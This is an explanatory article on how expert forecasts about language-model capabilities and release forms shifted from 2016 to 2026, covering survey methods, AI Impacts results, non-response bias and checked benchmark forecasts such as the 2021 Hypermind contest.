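# How expert predictions about language models and their release have changed, 2016 to 2026

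## What is predicted, who predicts it and how a change is measured

A language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns to predict text. Since 2016, researchers, forecasters and company leaders have given dates and probabilities for what these systems would be able to do. Some have also predicted whether developers would publish the strongest models or restrict access to them. Forecasting of AI began much earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys on when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1972.

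### The models and the targets

Developers build a language model by feeding a neural network a very large amount of text and adjusting its parameters (billions of internal numbers, also called weights) until it predicts the next piece of text well. Further training turns the result into a chatbot. The same model can also work as an agent, which uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

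Forecasts often refer to the same few models. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. It released ChatGPT, a simple chat interface to a language model, in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 it released o1, the first widely used model trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering, known as a reasoning model. OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. By December 2026 the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

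Many predictions concern a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems. FrontierMath, for example, consists of math problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Benchmarks are convenient for forecasting because the score shows who was right. But once the best systems get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years, and that test questions also leak into training data. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Researchers therefore can't keep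 asking forecasters the same benchmark question for a decade.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It has no maximum, and it depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR, the research organization that publishes these figures, estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours at 50% success. The best figure at 80% success was still an hour and a half in April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

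Other forecasts concern a general threshold. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will arrive, and most published timelines concern some version of human-level AI. The main series of researcher surveys uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A parallel question is about occupations rather than tasks. It defines full automation of labor (FAOL) as when people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than a human. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. They sound nearly identical, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, got answers about 70 years apart and could not explain the gap.

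Two forecasters can give very different dates for "human-level AI" because they define it differently, even if they agree about everything else. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

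### Forms of release

Developers may choose not to release a capable model to the public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Five forms of release are enough for tracking predictions.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | At most a paper or some sample outputs | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher, 2021 |
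| Limited to chosen users | Use of the model, by invitation or application | The parameters and the choice of users | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| API access | Use over the internet | The parameters and the power to cut users off | OpenAI's GPT-4, 2023 |
| Open weights | The parameters, to download and run | Often the training data and code | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, April 2026 |
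| Open weights with code and data | All that is needed to study or rebuild the model | Nothing essential | BigScience's BLOOM, 2022 |

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive the reply. Solaiman puts chat websites on a separate level because they give researchers less to work with. In both cases the parameters stay on the developer's machines, so "API access" here covers both. Some writers call this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it as allowing the developer to enforce rules of use, monitor customers and revoke access.

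A developer that openly releases a model's weights gives up most of that control. It cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and users can strip out safety filters, although the largest models need hardware that few people own. People often call the releases in both of the last two rows "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes a fully open release, which includes the source code and training data, from a merely downloadable one, which may omit either.

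In a staged release, the developer moves through the forms in the table over time, publishing smaller versions or admitting selected users before going further. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months. Solaiman classifies each system by the form its developer first chose, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can download it today. A prediction that a model "will be released" therefore means little unless it specifies a form and a date. Developers also don't always control how their models are released. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its makers opened a hosted version.

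The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own combined index of benchmark results.

### Who makes the predictions

The longest comparable record comes from surveys of published AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) drew on responses from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, about a fifth of those contacted. The 2023 survey in the same series had 2,778 respondents from six venues, 15% of those contacted. Respondents know the technology first-hand, but Grace and colleagues concede that these researchers' expertise is in AI research, not forecasting.

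Studies define "expert" differently, and the definition can bias the result. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticizes an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom for this reason. Only 29 of its 170 respondents were among the most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference devoted to building general intelligence and so presumably thought it could be built.

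A domain expert is anyone chosen for knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record, and need not be a computer scientist. The largest standing group of domain experts is part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers.

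LEAP also has 60 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. Most of them placed in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The contest began in 2011 and gathered more than a million forecasts on some 500 questions over four years, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. The questions were geopolitical, such as whether the euro would fall below a certain price or whether a president would flee. Whether that skill carries over to AI needs to be tested.

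Participants in online forecasts are self-selected. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can enter a probability, and the site combines the entries. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a rough probability. The AI Futures Project's annual survey is also open to anyone, and the people who choose to fill it in are unlikely to be typical. Its 2025 participants gave a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, far earlier than most academic samples did.

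The last group is named individuals, from bloggers who keep a running estimate to heads of companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* collects several predictions by company heads. In January 2025, for instance, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Such predictions have a date and a name attached, which many others lack. But company heads choose their own wording, often give no probability, and run businesses whose value depends on the outcome.

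### A forecast as a spread of probability

A careful forecaster gives probabilities for several dates rather than a single year. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that a capability arrives by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2080. The middle date is the median forecast, and the forecaster thinks the capability is equally likely to arrive before or after it. The other two dates are the 10th and 90th percentiles. A 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th, and if a forecaster sets such intervals well, the truth should fall outside about one in twenty of them. The same terms apply to quantities. The median LEAP expert thought generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, with a 25th percentile of 9%, which means a 75% chance of at least 9%.

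The median for a group is the middle answer, but surveys of dates often use a more elaborate method. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent and fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them, which gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by any given year. They averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average crosses 50%. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve but took the median of its two parameters across respondents. The results differ slightly for the 2016 survey, where Grace and colleagues report 2061 and Zhang and colleagues report 2058. Both methods assume that the probability eventually reaches 100%, so they cannot represent an answer of "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years.

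An interval on a chart of these results may show one person's uncertainty, the disagreement between people, or the statistical error in the group's average. A bigger sample shrinks only the statistical error, so a narrower interval does not necessarily mean that the experts agree more than before.

Some percentages in forecasts are not probabilities. LEAP asked its members to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed the wording after readers objected that a predicted vote share is different from a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote, for example, may have a 90% chance of winning.

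Once an event has happened or failed to happen, the usual measure of a probability's accuracy is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters are compared on their average score over many questions, preferably the same ones, since some questions are much easier than others.

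Lower scores are better under this rule, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For someone who believes the chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. LEAP ties part of its payments to scoring rules with this property, whereas the earlier researcher surveys paid participants the same regardless of accuracy.

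### Detecting a change

The simplest way to look for a change is to ask a new sample the same question a few years later. This shows whether opinion in a field has moved, but not whether anyone changed their mind, because the respondents are different people. A fast-growing field also gains many newcomers, who may have joined because they expect rapid progress. Changes in recruitment can also affect the results. When the researcher survey expanded from two venues to six in 2023, Grace and colleagues checked respondents from the original two separately and found very similar opinions. This rules out the added venues as the explanation for a change, but turnover within the original two could still explain it.

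Differences in question wording can also look like changes in opinion. In these surveys, half the respondents give probabilities for fixed years and half give years for fixed probabilities. In 2023 the first group placed HLMI 34 years away and the second placed it 17 years away. Changing the mix of the two question types would therefore shift the combined forecast even if respondents' views stayed the same.

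Surveying the same people again avoids the problem of turnover. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample and also returned to 49 people who had answered in 2016. The new sample gave 2060 as the year by which human-level AI was as likely as not, compared with 2058 for the 2016 sample. The returning group moved from 2062 to 2076, but that change was not statistically significant and could be chance in so small a group. The two groups also answered different questions. The returning group saw the original HLMI wording, while the new sample was asked about an easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier target should get an earlier date, so the similar results from the 2016 and 2019 samples may hide some shift toward later dates.

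A panel can also reveal movements that cancel out. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's historical importance after nine months, 15% of participants had moved up by more than one level and 11% had moved down by more than one. Two separate samples would have shown only the small difference in the average. Panels suffer from attrition, however. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, heard from 84 and could use 49. Those who keep answering may differ from those who stop. LEAP's members can also see how others answered, so a later forecast may partly reflect the group's earlier ones.

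A forecast should also change as time passes without the event. Someone who gave the event a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045 should name a median somewhat later than 2045 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2030 and they have learned nothing else. A forecaster whose median date stays the same for years has therefore responded to some evidence of faster progress.

To tell whether a revised forecast was an improvement, someone has to score old forecasts against results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* did so for a set of benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, while on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the forecast was 20 points too low. Such comparisons show the size and direction of the errors, but they are less independent than they look, because one strong year for AI raises most scores together.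 Scoring by deadline can also be harsh. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event forecast for July 7 that happens on July 14, which counts as a plain miss.

The larger difficulty is that forecasts can be scored only on questions that have resolved, and those are mostly near-term. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether people who do well on short-range questions also hold distinctive long-range views. If they do, their dates for human-level AI might deserve extra weight, but a good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead is still only indirect evidence of accuracy about 2050.

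## Surveys of AI researchers on when human-level AI will arrive

Most early polls of AI researchers were small and never repeated. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes several. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of the field, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose more than 50 years and 41% chose "never". In 2009, 21 people at a conference on building general intelligence estimated a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation, by 2040. The difference probably has more to do with who attended and what they were asked than with anything that happened between the two conferences. In one series of surveys that began in 2016, much larger samples have answered nearly identical questions each time.

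### Five surveys, 2012 to 2024

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of people in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming science continued without major disruption. Of the 549 people in the four groups, 170 (31%) replied, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2040.

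That date would have been about 2050 without the 72 respondents who had attended two Oxford conferences on general AI, whose median was 2040. The median was 2048 for attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited AI authors. Some people belonged to more than one group, and their answers count once for each.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led the series of surveys that began in 2016. These surveys use the more demanding version of HLMI, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so their later predicted dates don't show that researchers had grown more cautious since 2013. Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They too assume that science continues without major disruption.

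The 352 respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. For its next survey, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses (17%). These respondents forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 36.6 years. AI Impacts first reported this date as 2059 and later as 2060, one or two years earlier than the 2016 forecast.

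The 2023 survey took place only fourteen months later, and ChatGPT was released between the two. 2,778 researchers responded, and the forecast date moved up to 2047. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, using a method that discards the most extreme answers. In this group, the expected wait had shortened by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 17.4, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the change.

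AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which it analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The predicted date for HLMI moved another five years earlier, to 2042.

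| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (easier definition) | 170 | 31% | 2040 | about 27 | not asked |
| 2016 | 352 | about 20% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Sarma and colleagues describe moving-horizon bias, in which forecasters place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The evidence comes from a limited dataset, and the AI Impacts series as a whole doesn't fit the pattern, because the predicted wait shrank from 45 years to 18. But the two latest results do fall within the 15-to-25-year range. If the next few surveys also give about 18 years, the pattern will look more plausible.

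There is little newer evidence from researchers. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% said that artificial general intelligence already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer is no later than 2031. The poll defined it as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Because that definition leaves out physical work and cost, it would produce an earlier date than the AI Impacts question even if opinion had not changed since 2024. The poll suggests that many researchers now think some form of human-level AI is close, but its sample is so small that it is weak evidence for anything more precise.

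### Turning answers into one date

The analysts of the AI Impacts series fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability. Gamma curves start at zero on the day of the survey, rise toward 100% and can have a long tail of late dates. Two parameters determine a curve's shape and how far it stretches. If a respondent gives probability *p*ᵢ for year *t*ᵢ, the analysts choose the curve *F* that makes this sum as small as possible:

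(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

The published date is the year in which the average of everyone's curves reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers' curves put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 5%. The average is (90 + 40 + 5) / 3 = 45%, so the group's date is later than 2040. If the most skeptical researcher moves from 5% to 20% and the other two don't change, the average becomes 50% and the group's date becomes 2040, even though the skeptic still thinks arrival by then is unlikely. The published date can therefore change when only part of the sample has changed its forecasts.

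Averaging the years respondents gave would not give a useful forecast. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts. Among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of full automation of labor, the mean answer was about 784,000 years away, because the dataset records "never" as 100 million years. Averaging probabilities limits the influence of any one person, but it also hides differences among skeptics. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second person instead says 0.1%, which is ten times lower, the average only falls to 5.05%.

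The gamma curve is also flawed because it has only two parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points, and for some respondents the fit is very poor. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he used curves that match all three answers exactly, the group result barely changed, so this flaw does not explain the movement between surveys.

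The choice between mean and median matters more. Taking the median respondent's probability in each year gives a narrower spread of dates, with less chance of very early or very late arrival. Adamczewski prefers the median for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. With the original method, the 2023 curve for HLMI passes 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110.

### Language, coding and mathematics milestones

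Predicted dates for HLMI can't be checked for some time, but the surveys also ask about narrower tasks, 39 of them in 2023. Each task received about 250 estimates. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year, even if the lab chooses not to. A public demonstration therefore shows that a task is feasible, but a task can also be feasible without one.

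*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match an amateur translator by 2024, write a good high school essay by 2026 and write a bestselling book by 2049. Grace and colleagues compare forecasts from subsequent surveys with those from 2016 for 18 tasks, and the expected date had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for 3.

Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. The average shift was one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI. The table shows the change in expected wait for several language, coding and mathematics tasks, based on respondents who named years for fixed probabilities. The wait would have shortened by about a year between the two surveys even if nobody had revised a calendar date. The third column comes from Grace and colleagues' published ranking of milestones,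 and the last compares each task with AI systems at the end of 2026.

| Task | Reduction in expected wait, 2022 to 2023 (95% interval) | 50% chance by, in the 2023 survey | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2.5 years (−0.7 to 5.7) | 2028 | Yes |
| Write a high-grade high school history essay | 1.2 years (−0.2 to 2.7) | 2028 | Yes |
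| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2.7 years (−2.3 to 7.6) | 2028 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | 2.3 years (0.2 to 4.3) | 2028 | Yes |
| Build a website that takes payments | new in 2023 | 2028 | Yes |
| Fine-tune an open language model | new in 2023 | 2028 | Yes |
| Find and patch a flaw in widely used software | new in 2023 | 2033 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam math contest | 2.9 years (−4.9 to 10.8) | 2033 | Yes |
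| Write fiction good enough for the bestseller list | 6.1 years (2.4 to 9.7) | 2033 | Hard to judge |
| Prove new theorems fit for top journals | −0.1 years (−7.4 to 7.2) | between 2033 and 2047 | Yes |

Several of these intervals include zero, so the survey can't show that opinion changed on those tasks. The 1.2-year change for the essay is about what the passage of time alone would produce. Bestselling fiction is one of the few language tasks with a clear shift.

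The preprint by Grace and colleagues also gives a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song that experienced listeners could not tell from a new one by a particular artist. This is harder to score than building a working website, because it requires a blind test with listeners who know the artist well.

The language and coding results came at least as early as the 2023 sample expected, though some of the apparent caution comes from the survey's design. GPT-4 could already write a sorting function and a passable school essay in March 2023, seven months before the researchers answered. AI Impacts kept such tasks on the list to compare the answers with those from earlier years. A gamma curve also starts on the day of the survey, so its 50% year is always in the future, even for a task AI can already do.

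The larger error was in mathematics. The 2023 sample expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it proved publishable theorems or solved a long-standing open problem. By late 2026 AI had done both mathematical tasks, but whether it could write such a novel was still a matter of taste. The sample's forecasts were also inconsistent, because they placed the solution of a long-standing problem later than HLMI, which by definition includes every task that human workers do, including mathematics.

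### Tasks and occupations

The inconsistency is much larger for questions about whole occupations. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the HLMI standard to every occupation instead of every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. This 69-year gap is more than five times the 13-year shift that drew attention to the survey. Portfolio reports that the gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round.

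Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions that might contribute to the gap in answers. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The other difference is that before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automated, then name an occupation they think will be among the last. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate, they may well give a later date. In 2023, respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs, which they know best.

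The survey randomly assigns each respondent one of the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual contradicted themselves. But because the assignment is random, the gap can't come from one group being more optimistic than the other.

The researchers' experience in their own areas offers a rough check on these forecasts. The 2023 survey asked respondents how far AI had come toward human-level ability in the area where they had worked longest, and over how many years. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 years until human-level performance, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The comparison is loose, because the areas range from speech recognition to methods such as reinforcement learning, and reaching human level in half of them would not amount to HLMI. Most respondents also said progress in their area had sped up,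 which would make the straight-line estimate too long.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling puts the 50% date 26 years later than the usual HLMI date of 2047, a difference twice as large as the change between 2022 and 2023. He is only moderately confident that pooling is right, but his reason for it is practical. He checked 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Readers of those papers would mostly learn that researchers expect human-level AI around 2047, without learning that a similar question produced a date in the next century.

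The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates makes any particular year from these surveys doubtful. It casts much less doubt on the finding that expectations moved after 2022, because each survey asks both questions in nearly the same words and both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. From 2016 to 2022, by contrast, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later, though only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The surveys give no good reason to think that opinion shifted in either direction during those six years.

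### Years and probabilities

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who were asked for probabilities at fixed years gave answers that imply later dates than those who were asked for years at fixed probabilities. Adamczewski shows the size of this effect before any curve fitting. In 2023, the median respondent who was asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI said 20. The median respondent who was asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years said 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

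The two question formats produced forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) that seem hard to reconcile. People asked to name a year for a 50% chance gave a median of 70 years, while people asked for the probability 50 years from now gave a median of 10%. The average of the FAOL curves also doesn't show how divided respondents were. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents has a probability near zero and another has a probability near 100%, with fewer in between.

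Each survey used the two formats equally, so the mixture stayed constant from one survey to the next. The format also does not seem to have caused the 2023 shift. Grace and colleagues note that even the format that tends to produce later dates gave an estimate of 34 years until HLMI in 2023, down from 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers contacted for the 2023 survey did not respond. Critics argue that people who care little about AI's long-term future would ignore such a survey, so those who respond would be unusually interested in the subject. Much of the dispute has been about the survey's estimates of human extinction risk, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but the same bias could affect its forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

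Katja Grace replied to the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, arguing that a 15% response rate is normal for this kind of survey. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26%, with about 10% expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. A later survey of AI researchers with similar recruitment got 4%. AI Impacts' invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group first tested the effect of payment by offering it to about 1,000 people and not to another 1,000. Those offered payment responded more often, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

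Grace also rejects the claim that many respondents skipped questions or gave up. Some questions have far fewer answers than others because each went to a random part of the sample. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end, so few could have left because the questions annoyed them. These figures don't cover people who never opened the survey, however, and about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any.

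To learn how non-respondents differed, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Citation count had no significant effect on HLMI dates, but region did. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so correcting for region would make the group's date slightly earlier.

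The shortage of industry researchers may be more serious. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. People at these companies see new models before anyone else, and a survey of published authors will tend to miss what they know.

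Grace's best evidence against bias from enthusiasts applies only to the extinction question. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median risk was still 5%. She gives no matching figure for dates, but only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Because the method averages probabilities, a group of that size can change the average for any year by at most 7.6 percentage points, and only if all its members are certain HLMI will arrive by then and everyone else is certain it won't.

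She also concedes that answers vary with the wording, and that they are so widely spread that most individual respondents must be far from the truth, even if the group average is accurate. She accepts that some bias from non-response is hard to remove, and suggests paying a few people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents think differently. Comparisons over time depend on whether this bias changes, and the fall in the response rate to 10% in 2024 leaves more room for that than there was in 2023.

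### What language researchers believed about scaling

When human-level AI will arrive depends partly on whether existing methods are enough to reach it. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues put that question to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the results of this survey, known as the NLP Community Metasurvey. Grace and colleagues note that 327 people took part out of a target population of 6,323, or about 5%. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a list of statements. The survey is called a metasurvey because they also guessed what share of the other respondents would agree with each statement.

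One statement said that scaling up existing techniques, by making models larger and training them on more data, would be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem, given the computing power and data that might become available this century. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would. They overestimated support for scaling but underestimated how many of their colleagues thought linguistic structure was necessary for solving the field's problems.

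It is still unclear who was right about scaling, because the statement covers the rest of the century and progress since 2022 has come from new training methods, such as those behind reasoning models, as well as from size. Researchers who doubted scaling did not always have low expectations for AI. In the same survey, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

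Some AI researchers seem to misjudge their colleagues' views, which is a reason for caution about informal claims of what "the field" expects. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 of its survey respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% a moderate amount and 10% a lot. Yet when Adamczewski pooled the answers about HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL), the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%. The wording of the questions explains part of this spread, but the range is wide enough to suggest that many of the 44% overestimated how much researchers agreed.

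## Forecasts of test scores, checked against the results

Since 2021, several groups have checked forecasts of benchmark scores against the results. The first forecasts were far too low for language models. Some later ones were close, but different people made them about different tests, so it is hard to tell whether forecasters had improved.

### The 2021 contest on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Participants predicted the highest score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of high school math contest problems with no answer choices. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level.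 The other two cover vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system recognizes actions in video, and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether it still recognizes pictures altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% |

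The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to nearly double within a year. They expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because its problems were far beyond any model. In June 2022, Google's Minerva, a language model with additional training on scientific papers and math web pages, scored 50.3%, about three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

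The participants assigned probabilities to the full range of possible results for each score, so the gap between 12.7% and 50.3% is not the only measure of their error. Someone who expects 12.7% but thinks 50% quite possible has made a better forecast than someone who expects 12.7% and all but rules out anything above 25%. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) places the first year's results in the far right tail of the forecasts, among scores so high that the participants had given them very little probability.

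The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, while both vision results fell inside. If 90% intervals are well set and the four results are independent, the chance of two or more misses is

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05

Scores on MATH and MMLU tend to rise together, so the real chance is somewhat higher. Bad luck is a possible explanation, but not a very likely one.

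Hypermind's software may have made the intervals too narrow because it capped the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a forecast spreads around its center. A cap can greatly reduce the probability a forecast gives to extreme scores. For a bell curve centered on 12.7% with a standard deviation of 6 points, the chance of a score of 50.3% or more is less than one in a billion. With 12 points it is about one in a thousand, and with 20 points it is about 3%. A bell curve is also the wrong shape for someone who expects a small gain but wants to allow for one big jump.

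The cap explains only part of the error. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, had not reached the limit on the MATH question. He thought that with more flexible software he would have given high scores more weight, but that the actual score of 50.3% would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he thought there was about a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have included the result. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score with no limit on its spread. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

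The prizes were also small. For each benchmark, 60 to 70 participants shared $5,000 across all four years, so the average payout was about $20 per person per question.

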